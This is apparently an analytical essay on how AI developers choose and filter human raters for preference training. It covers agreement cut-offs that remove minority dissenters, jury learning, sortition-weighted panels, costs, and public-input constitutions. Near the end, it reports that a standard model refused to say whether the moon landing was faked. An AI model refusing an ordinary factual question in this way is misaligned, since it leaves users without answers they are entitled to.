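OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters with a test that had a soft cut-off of 75 percent agreement with its own researchers. Like a peremptory challenge, such a filter removes people without anyone having to show that they are unfit. But it is more consistent than a lawyer's hunch, because it applies the same cut-off to every candidate.

In other ways a filter is harder to defend than peremptory strikes. A prosecutor with six strikes has to leave some doubtful jurors in place, but a developer can reject every rater below its cutoff. The defense can also offset the prosecutor's strikes with its own, whereas nobody offsets the developer's rejections when it filters raters by whether they agree with it. If Maricopa County's prosecutors had been the only ones with strikes in 2019, nothing would have balanced their tendency to remove Black people.

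An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 careful people apply to be raters, and 20 percent of them belong to a minority with somewhat different values. Agreement scores average 80 percent for the majority and 72 percent for the minority, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

A cut-off of 75 is one standard deviation below the majority's average, so about 84 percent of the majority pass. It is 0.6 standard deviations above the minority's average, so about 27 percent of the minority pass. That leaves 673 people from the majority and 55 from the minority, so the minority's share falls from 20 percent to 7.5 percent.

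| Cut-off | Majority who pass | Minority who pass | Minority's share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | 66% | 14.4% |
| 75% | 84% | 27% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 5% | 2.7% |

A difference of only eight points in average agreement with the developer is enough to remove most of the minority. Removing them can also change which answer most raters prefer. If 90 percent of the minority and 42 percent of the majority want the chatbot to refuse a certain request, refusal has 52 percent support among all applicants but 46 percent among those who pass.

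Measuring agreement with other raters does not solve the problem. Suppose two people from the same group agree 85 percent of the time and two people from different groups agree 70 percent of the time. If a minority makes up 20 percent of the raters, its members agree with other raters 73 percent of the time on average. If its share falls to 7.5 percent, that figure drops to 71 percent, because fewer people like them remain. A developer that repeatedly removes raters with low agreement therefore makes the filter stricter for the minority each time.

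Some researchers give the final say to raters who tend to agree with others. *HQP* (2023), a dataset of online propaganda, sent disputed posts back to 25 raters chosen for how well they agreed with other raters and with the researchers' own labels. One disputed post said that anyone who still supported Biden owed America an apology. Whether a rater calls that propaganda probably depends on their politics, so choosing raters by agreement could decide the label in advance.

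### Filters tested on real raters

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well filters tell careless or dishonest raters from people who merely disagree. They looked for datasets that still included raters who had failed separate quality checks, but only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 failed the checks. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 failed.

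The researchers scored every rater by three common methods, removed the lowest scorers, and compared the remaining answers with those of all the genuine raters. The filters often removed dissenters instead of bad raters. Removing fewer than 5 percent of raters worked best, and beyond that every method moved the average answer further from the genuine raters' average. In the Mechanical Turk data, no filter classified raters as good or bad more accurately than treating them all as good.

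A 5 percent limit would leave most of the bad raters in place, since they made up 15 and 19 percent of the two groups. But the 75 percent cut-off in the example above removes 27 percent of the applicants, all of them careful.

The filters failed partly because they assume bad raters answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues found that most bad raters' answers looked much like everyone else's, and that those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. On a question where most people say "no", someone who always clicks "no" will agree with the majority and pass the filter, while a thoughtful person who sometimes says "yes" may be removed.

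Filters can also remove people unevenly by political party. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used a quality score based on agreement to filter raters in two datasets of offensive comments. The filter removed twelve Republicans, three Democrats and two independents from one dataset, and nearly equal numbers of each from the other. The Republicans in the first dataset may have been less careful, so the gap doesn't prove that the filter removed people for conservative opinions. A developer should still investigate a gap like that before discarding anyone's answers.

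Published agreement figures don't show these removals. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement scores require removing raters or answers that diverge. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), filtering raised a measure of agreement between two raters from 0.38 to 0.49. The paper warns against treating the higher figure as a correction, because that figure describes only the data that remain. A developer that reports high agreement among its raters should also report how many raters it removed.

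### Telling carelessness from dissent

The best argument for filters is that they also remove careless raters, since someone who clicks at random will match the developer only about half the time. Filters are also inexpensive, and when raters are supposed to extend the developer's judgment, as Coyne says, agreement is a fair measure of how well they do the job.

For a panel meant to represent the public, though, random clicking does limited harm. If 60 percent of careful raters prefer an answer and one rater in ten clicks at random, the recorded figure is 59 percent. Raters who always pick the answer on the left have the same effect if the developer shuffles the answers' positions. But on a yes-or-no question, if one rater in ten always clicks "no", 60 percent support falls to 54 percent.

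Shuffling also makes it easier to detect people who keep clicking the same option. For *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers, researchers excluded workers who chose one of four options about two-thirds of the time or more. That pattern could sometimes be sincere if each option has a fixed meaning, but when chatbot responses are shuffled, a preference for whichever appears on the left can't reflect an opinion about the chatbots.

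Testing whether raters agree with themselves, using the repeated pairs described earlier, is a better general check than testing whether they agree with others. The next table shows the results of both checks for 1,000 raters, of whom 100 click at random. The other 900 are careful, with the same 20 percent minority and agreement scores as before. The check on repeated pairs catches 98 percent of random clickers and wrongly removes 7 percent of careful raters, as in the earlier example.

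| | Agreement filter at 75% | Repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random clickers removed, of 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Careful majority raters removed, of 720 | 114 | 50 |
| Careful minority raters removed, of 180 | 131 | 13 |
| Minority's share of the careful raters left | 7.5% | 20% |

Fewer than a third of the people removed by the agreement filter were careless, compared with about 60 percent of those removed by the repeated pairs. This comparison assumes that the minority and the majority are equally consistent. If the minority reads English less fluently or finds the choices harder, its members will contradict themselves more often, which is another reason to use pairs with an obvious difference.

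Repeated pairs will not catch a program that answers consistently, or a person who follows a simple rule such as always choosing the longer answer. A statistical model can help by detecting disagreement that members of the same group share. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents such a model. In tests, its estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. It was less reliable when few minority raters had judged an item, which is when a minority most needs protection. A developer using such a model should have several people from each group judge some of the same prompts.

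### A check on removals

A panel meant to represent the public should have no agreement filter on questions of taste or values. Arizona took the same approach with juries when it abolished peremptory challenges, and it is easier for a developer, who can directly test how carefully raters work. Letting a consumer group remove raters too, to balance the developer's removals, would be a poor substitute. Each side would remove the people it most disagreed with, so the average opinion might stay the same while strong opinions on both sides were lost. Losing them may help a jury to be impartial, but it makes a panel a less accurate measure of what people think.

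Other screening can still remove dissenters, as when a developer drops people for working too fast or writing poorly. The screening protocol outlined earlier would record whom the developer removed and why, and a check modeled on *Batson* could use those records to detect when screening removes dissenters.

The first step is to compare removal rates between groups. The groups should be based on opinions, which raters can report in a short survey before they start, as well as on age and level of education. Even a small team can provide useful evidence. If a developer removes six of eight minority raters and five of 32 others, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about once in 400 times. Washington's rule suggests that a gap like this should be enough to require an explanation, without proof of the developer's intent.

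At the second step, the outside reviewer reads the developer's reasons. Some reasons should count as invalid unless the developer can justify them, as in Washington and California. These should include low agreement on questions about values and a supervisor's impression that someone has a bad attitude.

At the third step, an outside reviewer compares the people removed with similar people who stayed. Suppose the developer says it removed 30 raters for working too fast, and the reviewer finds that 90 raters, including those 30, worked equally fast. The developer removed five of the 50 who usually agreed with it (10 percent) and 25 of the 40 who often disagreed (63 percent). Speed cannot explain the difference between these rates.

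As *Pitchford* shows, this step is easy to skip. Raters have no lawyers to insist on it, so the developer should have to show that the review took place before training begins. If the reason is a pretext, the developer should reinstate the raters and restore their comparisons. If the reason is genuine but removes one group far more often, as the Michigan defendant says that state's rule does, the reviewer should ask whether a narrower test would be enough. For instance, a developer worried about speed could give fast workers the repeated pairs and keep everyone who passes.

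## What happens when a model is trained on a panel drawn by lot

Selecting raters carefully is worthwhile only if different raters would produce a different model. Recent studies suggest they would, although a person's age, sex or politics doesn't predict well how they will judge a particular answer. One research team has trained chatbots on a panel drawn by lot, and the chatbots did well, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the lottery.

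### How much raters' backgrounds matter

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers from a common set of 1,761, all written in response to prompts about gender. They scored the answers on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than white participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them 41 percent less helpful than the youngest group did.

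These differences are probably smaller than they sound, because the kind of statistical model used normally measures odds. If 30 percent of women would call an answer toxic, 18 percent lower odds means about 26 percent of men would. The researchers tested whether sex, age, politics and ethnicity affected each of the five scores, and found a significant effect in 7 of the 20 combinations.

People from the same group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), participants in a project on public space compared a fine-tuned model with the original, and no single demographic factor dominated their preferences. The two participants who showed no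 clear preference had joined late and missed the workshops, so preferences may have depended on the workshop discussions as well as on demographics.

Demographics can explain very little about individuals and still matter for a panel. Suppose that answer A appeals to 55 percent of one half of the public and 45 percent of the other half. Someone who knows which half a rater belongs to can guess the rater's choice correctly only 55 percent of the time, and group membership explains 1 percent of the variation in choices. But a panel drawn 90 percent from the first half would favor A by 54 to 46, while the public is evenly split. In general,

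error in the panel's support = (group's share of the panel − its share of the public) × (group's support − everyone else's support)

In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's raters, the share without a degree was about 57 percentage points lower than among American adults. If support for an answer differed by 10 points between people with and without degrees, that shortfall would have shifted the raters' overall support by nearly 6 points. A shift of that size is enough to change which answer wins when support is almost evenly split, but not when one answer is much more popular.

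The largest recent study found that people's preferences between models varied most with age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. Across the 28 models ranked, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

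Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a slight difference in taste could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, and older people may have chosen different ones. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits people for such studies and benefits if developers believe demographics matter.

Participants in the study declared a tie 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65 percent of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety. Rating ordinary conversations may therefore reveal little about a panel's views on safety. A developer that wants those views needs to show the panel prompts for which the models' answers differ in safety.

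### From ratings to behavior

Differences between raters can persist in the models trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. On the same measure, models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. These scores don't show that liberals or women are better raters, because the researchers chose which two qualities to measure, and another group might care more about something else.

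*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether a model learns the views of the particular people who trained it or drifts towards popular answers. It divided people into groups in five ways and trained four base models on the different groups' survey answers. It then checked whether a model picked its own group's most common answer more often than a model trained on another group did. With direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, this held clearly in 16 of the 20 cases. The effect was largest for political groups.

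Training brought the models closer to every group, but the groups that were already ahead gained the most, so the gaps widened even though all groups had the same amount of training. An equal number of comparisons from each group therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will serve all groups equally well.

### Choosing whose predicted votes count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes, in courtroom terms, an early way to control whose judgments a system follows. The system in this case is software that decides whether an online comment is toxic. Such software usually learns from the majority label for each comment, which hides a lot of dissent. Gordon and colleagues report that standard software scores 0.95 out of 1 when judged against majority labels, but only 0.73 once dissenting labels count.

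Their method lets the user say who should decide:

1. It starts with a dataset that records which rater gave each label and what that rater's characteristics are.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a comment that nobody has rated, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
3. The user describes a jury, such as six men and six women, divided evenly between white, Hispanic, Black and Asian American or Pacific Islander members.
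4. The program fills those seats at random with matching raters, predicts their votes and averages them. It does this many times with different raters, and reports the median of the averages.

Predicting individuals' votes avoids treating a group as if all its members thought alike. The user can also see who dissented and ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with this system. Their juries gave non-white raters 2.9 times the representation they had in a large existing dataset, and non-binary raters 31.5 times. This changed 14 percent of the decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for every juror.

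Jury learning selects jurors at random only within the seats that the user has defined, so it does not prevent a user from setting up a friendly jury. The moderators had good reasons to favor groups that are often harassed online, but a developer could use the same freedom to fill the seats with its admirers. The jurors also never read the comment, because the system guesses how each of them would rate it. If a dataset contains only a few non-binary raters, guesses about those few people will fill every seat reserved for non-binary jurors.

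### The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel

A citizens' assembly selects its members by lottery instead of letting the user choose them. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), applies this lottery to training a chatbot. The details that follow come from the first version of the paper.

The researchers drew their panel from the participants in PRISM instead of recruiting people themselves. PRISM is a public dataset from 2024 in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. It suits this purpose because it links each person's ratings to a survey of their background, which preference datasets rarely do. The researchers turned the ratings into 57,750 preference comparisons by 1,394 raters, or about 41 each.

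They set quotas on seven characteristics to match the US adult population, and used LEXIMIN, the rule that makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, to work out a lottery over panels of 145. They then used the lottery in two ways:

- **Hard Panel** draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons.
- **Soft Panel** keeps every comparison, but weights each rater by their probability of being selected.

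Both start from a rater's average loss. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows the less a model favors the answer the rater chose. If rater i made N_i comparisons, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, then

L_i(θ) = (1 / N_i) × Σ ℓ(θ; comparison), summed over rater i's comparisons

Dividing by N_i gives each rater one vote, however many comparisons they made, so a few prolific raters cannot dominate as they could in Anthropic's red-teaming project. For a panel S with k members, the Hard Panel minimizes

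L_hard(θ) = (1 / k) × Σ L_i(θ), summed over the raters in S

Writing π_i for rater i's selection probability, the Soft Panel minimizes

L_soft(θ) = Σ π_i × L_i(θ) / Σ π_i, summed over all the raters in the pool

For any given model, L_soft equals the average value of L_hard over all the panels the lottery might draw. Rater i is on the panel with probability π_i and contributes L_i(θ) / k when selected, so their average contribution is π_i × L_i(θ) / k. Adding these up over the pool gives (1 / k) × Σ π_i × L_i(θ). The selection probabilities add up to k, as noted earlier, so replacing k with Σ π_i gives L_soft.

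In the twelve-person pool used earlier, LEXIMIN gave each female non-graduate a 0.75 chance of selection and everyone else 0.25. Under the Soft Panel, each female non-graduate's opinion would therefore count three times as much as that of anyone outside that group. The six male graduates, half the pool, would have 37.5 percent of the total weight, and men and women would have equal total weight, as the quotas require.

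### The test

The researchers trained three versions of Meta's Llama, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They started from base models so that earlier preference training could not affect the comparison. For each size they compared five models: the unmodified base model, one trained on the full pool, one for each of the two panel methods, and one trained on PRISM's own US-representative subset of 230 raters.

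To test the models, the researchers used a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and every model answered them. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst. It did so five times, with the answers in a different order each time.

In the table, a model's score is the average number of its four rivals that it beat. A model no better or worse than the others would score 2.

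| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Score, 1B | Score, 3B | Score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750, weighted | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |

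In direct comparisons between the largest models, the Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8 percent of the time and the US-subset model 57.6 percent of the time. The Soft Panel model beat the full-pool model 52.0 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about ±1.5 points, so chance variation in the questions GPT-5.2 wrote is unlikely to explain any of these leads.

### Why the Hard Panel may have won

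At the largest size, training on the full pool raised the score by 0.44 over the base model, and switching from the full pool to the Hard Panel raised it by another 0.53. If the Hard Panel did better because it was more representative, choosing the right tenth of the raters would matter more than training on human preferences in the first place, which would be remarkable.

The equation above gives a reason for doubt, because Soft Panel training is designed to minimize L_soft, and a model trained on a single drawn panel can at best equal the Soft Panel model by that measure. Something else must explain the single-panel model's large lead. The panel drawn may have been unusually good by chance, the models may not have finished learning when training stopped, or the test may have rewarded something other than agreement with a representative mix of raters.

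The result may be due to luck, because the researchers drew only one panel. On an evenly divided question, a random panel of 145 will typically differ from the population by about 4 percentage points. The confidence intervals account for variation in the questions but not in the panel. Getting the same order at three model sizes doesn't rule out luck either, since all three results may depend on the same 145 people.

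The amount of data also differed. The researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, so training used each of the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times and each of the full pool's only twice. The two models trained on small sets of comparisons beat the two trained on the whole pool at every size, and the model trained on the smallest set did best. Repetition may have changed the models' style in a way that GPT-5.2 favored, regardless of who the raters were.

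Training on the small sets had changed the models more than training on the full pool, so the researchers retrained them for fewer steps until the changes were about the same size. The ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the full pool fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. That makes it unlikely that the Hard Panel led only because it changed the model more. But the retraining still used each of its comparisons about 12 times, so the effect of repetition is still unknown.

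A better control would be to train on 145 raters drawn at random from PRISM without quotas. None of the five models in the paper's first version does this. If models trained on random groups of 145 scored as high as the Hard Panel model, the quotas would not have improved its score. Testing perhaps twenty groups of each kind would also show how much the scores depend on which raters happen to be drawn.

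The panel's makeup also fits poorly with the paper's explanation. Its quotas were meant to reproduce the American public, but the researchers let people from other countries fill seats because limiting the panel to Americans would have left too few raters to choose from. Only 56 of the 145 members belonged to PRISM's US group, and another 27 came from Britain. This mostly foreign panel still beat PRISM's own US sample, which one might expect to do better because the principles in the test came from Americans.

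The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN partly explains the result, because it protects people with rare combinations of characteristics and gives people with identical characteristics equal chances. However, these are properties of the lottery and appear over many draws. The Soft Panel, which uses the same probabilities directly, gained very little.

That small gain is the more informative result. The Soft Panel and the full pool had the same raters, comparisons and number of training steps, and training changed both models by nearly the same amount, so little besides the weighting can explain the difference. Weighting PRISM's raters to resemble the American public therefore seems to raise the model's win rate from 50% to about 52%. Some of that gain could be chance, since training the same model twice rarely gives identical results.

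All these figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgments. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, but that shows only that it was consistent. It chose the longer of two answers 53.7 percent of the time, a bias too weak to explain the Hard Panel's lead. A stronger test would be to have a new representative sample of Americans compare the answers.

### A second dataset

In its version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* adds other panel sizes and ways of weighting raters, as well as a second preference dataset. It now describes the benefit as dependent on the dataset. The Hard Panel still gives the strongest result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive where selecting a panel means discarding a lot of better data.

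On a question that divides raters evenly, the typical chance error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,394 raters and 4.2 points with 145. Discarding nine-tenths of the pool therefore improves accuracy only if the pool's skew had distorted the result by more than about 4 points. If two groups differ in opinion by 10 points, the formula given earlier implies that one group's share of the pool would have to be wrong by 40 points to cause that much distortion.

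Weighting loses less information. Statisticians estimate how many equally weighted people a weighted group is worth with

effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the twelve-person pool, the Soft Panel's weights give an effective sample size of 4² / 1.75, or about 9 raters. Correcting the balance this way loses the equivalent of about three raters, whereas a Hard Panel of four loses eight. A developer that already has a large set of comparisons and knows its raters' backgrounds should normally start with the Soft Panel.

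A developer that has yet to collect any data can first draw a panel by lot, then pay its members for as many comparisons as it needs, without having to discard any data. PRISM cannot show how well that would work, because its raters had signed up with Prolific before anyone drew lots.

### How to combine a panel's judgments

A representative panel can still produce a chatbot that ignores minority preferences. If 60 percent of the panel prefers answer A and 40 percent prefers B, the reward model described earlier will score A about 0.4 points higher. A language model trained hard to raise that score will give A nearly every time. Drawing the panel by lot makes it more likely that most of the public also prefers A, but the model will still rarely give the answer the other 40 percent prefer.

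How the developer combines raters' judgments can make a large difference. When Ali and colleagues trained models on every rater's score, toxicity fell by about 53 percent more than when they used the majority's rating of each answer. They think such technical choices matter more than the raters' demographics, but the comparison is rough because they report demographic effects in percentage points and technical effects as relative changes.

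*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) revives the jury idea for chatbots, with a reward model in place of each juror. Early tests on PRISM data suggest that the jury's composition and the voting rule can both change the outcome substantially, especially when the jurors' preferences differ widely. A developer that draws its panel by lot should therefore announce the voting rule before the draw, because choosing the rule after seeing the votes would give it back some of the control it had given up.

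Other methods are designed to preserve the split in preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning a model in proportion to how preferences divide in the population. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues learn several reward functions instead of one. Each leads to a model that behaves differently, so that the mix of models reflects the range of opinion among raters.

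The method of Halpern and colleagues works without data on who the raters are or which groups they belong to. This protects raters' privacy and lets the method detect divisions that no demographic form records. But it also can't detect a skewed pool, so it needs a representative panel as much as ordinary training does.

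## What a panel would cost and where in training it could be used

A panel drawn by lot costs more than contractors doing the same work, mainly because the developer has to write to many people for each one who accepts. The difference is modest if each member rates for a couple of days. AI companies have asked groups of 500 to 1,000 people how their systems should behave, but the companies did not choose them by lot and kept the final decision.

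### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

PRISM's raters supplied about 41 comparisons each. Collecting 100,000 comparisons at 40 per person would take 2,500 people. If 4 percent of invitees accept, a developer would need to send at least 62,500 invitations.

Quotas push the number up. Take the earlier example of a group that makes up 30 percent of the public and accepts at a rate of 2 percent, while everyone else accepts at 6 percent. The group should fill 750 of the 2,500 seats. To find 750 volunteers from it by writing to random addresses, the developer has to send

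750 / (0.30 × 0.02) = 125,000 letters

If the panel's organizer knew exactly which households belonged to the group, about 67,000 letters would be enough. In practice, it could only send more letters to certain neighborhoods, which would give part of that saving.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, paid the people who compared their models at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. The table applies that rate to three teams. It assumes that

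- a comparison takes five minutes,
- a letter costs $2, including the handling of replies,
- training takes one hour for a panel member and ten for a contractor, and
- 200 people take a paid one-hour test for the 40 contractor jobs.

| | 40 contractors | Panel of 500 | Panel of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per person | 2,500 | 200 | 40 |
| Rating time per person | 208 hours | 17 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
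| Letters, with quotas | None | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| Recruitment | $3,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Training | $6,000 | $8,000 | $39,000 |
| Rating | $129,000 | $129,000 | $129,000 |
| Total | $138,000 | $187,000 | $418,000 |

The panel of 500 costs about a third more than the contractors, and the panel of 2,500 costs three times as much as the contractors. The larger panel adds little accuracy on most questions. When the public is evenly divided, a random panel of 500 typically misses the true split by 2.2 percentage points and a panel of 2,500 by 1 point. The larger panel is worth its price mainly if the developer cares about small groups, since a group that makes up 2 percent of the public would have about 10 members on the smaller panel and 50 on the larger one.

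Rankings would save time. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, so seven rankings are enough for 40. If a ranking takes ten minutes, the cost of 100,000 comparisons falls from $129,000 to about $43,000. But six comparisons from one ranking contain less information than six made separately, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C.

The budget leaves out staff, software and any discussion among the members, and discussion can be expensive. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million British trial of online deliberation with two local councils. In Camden, a London borough, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care. The organizers then randomly selected 41 of them, in a mix that reflected the borough, for three online sessions. The €1 million also covers other phases and the second council, so one panel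 would cost less. But a developer that wants its raters to deliberate should still expect to spend much more than the table suggests.

### Four uses compared

A panel could do more than rate ordinary answers. The next table compares four uses, assuming that voting on rules takes each person an hour and that each judgment on a contested case takes half an hour, including time to read a briefing.

| Use | Judgments | Paid hours | What depends on the result |
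|---|---|---|---|
| Rating ordinary comparisons | 100,000, one for each pair of answers | 8,300 | Each judgment is one training example among 100,000 |
| Writing and ranking rules | About 38,000 quick votes by 1,000 people | 1,000 | Each rule may decide thousands of comparisons |
| Deciding contested cases | 20,000, with 100 people on each of 200 cases | 10,000 | Each decision settles how the chatbot handles a disputed subject |
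| Checking an AI rater | 7,700, with five people on each of 1,540 comparisons | 640 | The check shows whether to trust all of the AI rater's choices |

A panel's strengths are least useful in ordinary comparisons. In many of them, one answer is clearer or more accurate, so the raters' backgrounds matter less. A developer could leave these to contractors and give the panel only the kinds of prompts on which groups disagreed in a pilot.

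An hour a panel spends writing rules influences training far more than an hour spent rating outputs. If the model that compares responses in Constitutional AI applies one of 75 principles to each of 300,000 comparisons, each principle is used for about 4,000 of them. However, people who support the same rules may still disagree about how to apply them. For example, nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be both honest and kind, but they may disagree about what it should tell a dying patient who asks for reassurance.

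Contested cases bring out such conflicts, and a representative panel's authority matters most in these cases. Judging them takes about as many hours as the 100,000 comparisons because each person needs time to think, and the result is still imprecise. With 100 people on a case, chance typically shifts the result by 5 points, so the developer should treat a vote of 53 to 47 as a tie.

Checking an AI rater is cheap because the developer only needs a random sample of its choices. If people agree with the AI rater a share p of the time, the number of comparisons needed to measure p to within a given margin, with 95 percent confidence, is

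n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

To estimate an agreement rate of 80 percent with a margin of 2 points, the developer needs a sample of about 1,540 comparisons, whether the AI rater has made 100,000 or ten million. Several people should judge each comparison in the sample, because the developer also needs to know how often people agree with one another. If two panel members agree 75 percent of the time, an AI rater that agrees with members 75 percent of the time predicts their choices as well as another member would. The developer should also calculate the rate separately for each group, since an AI rater can have a high overall rate but agree with graduates more often than with everyone else.

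A panel could also judge debates, hearing two AI systems argue for opposite answers and deciding which is right, much as jurors do. If 25 people each spent half an hour on each of 100 debates, the work would take 1,250 hours in total. Panelists may reward the more persuasive system, so the developer should include some questions whose answers it already knows to check for this. Choosing panelists by lottery matters less when the dispute is about a fact, because the panel then doesn't need to represent anyone to do its job, which is to find the right answer.

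### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had the public write rules in 2023. The exercise, which Huang and colleagues describe, produced the 75 principles that other researchers later used to test the Hard Panel.

The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 US adults who together resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not track race. This method is closer to filling quotas from an opt-in survey group than to a lottery. The researchers also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because trials without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed a large minority.

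Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers first wrote 21 statements as examples, because people in the trials had been confused without them. Each participant normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

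During moderation, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One such demand was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do at the time. Excluding that demand would be harder to defend for an AI agent that can send messages.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by

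group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

They kept the highest-scoring statements until the list held 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This set an effective minimum score of 0.723, which requires about 85 percent agreement in each group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The score limits majority rule. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386, so a statement accepted by everyone in A and 65 percent of B has the support of about 88 percent of all participants, but it scores only 0.65 and fails. However, the score protects only minorities large enough to shape a group. If 5 percent of participants reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score cannot fall below about 0.86, and the statement passes.

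About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The results were as follows:

- On tests of language understanding and mathematics, the models did equally well.
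- On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.
- Raters found the two about equally helpful. The standard model did slightly better on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons, and the difference was barely significant.
- On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum.

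The political result seems odd for a model trained on the public's rules. Huang and colleagues think the model declined to give an opinion more often because the public had asked for impartiality. A model that follows people's wishes about how a chatbot should behave may therefore sound less like those people. The public model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

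Nobody directly measured whether the public model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. A panel could help by comparing samples of the model's answers with the principle meant to govern them. The process also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Huang and colleagues do not describe any commitment to use the public constitution in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that in January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution with one that moves away from a simple list of principles. A long, reasoned document would be harder for the public to vote on statement by statement than a list. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that the new constitution explicitly makes Anthropic the one who decides.

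### OpenAI's public input

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked the public about cases instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, reviewed prompts on which the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. That comes to between 30,000 and 120,000 pairwise comparisons, so a developer has already collected about as many lay judgments as the budget above assumes.

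OpenAI used participants' rankings of answers to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This is an example of checking an AI rater against the public, but the 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another.

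A researcher and an automated system each proposed changes to the Spec that would reduce these gaps. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation.

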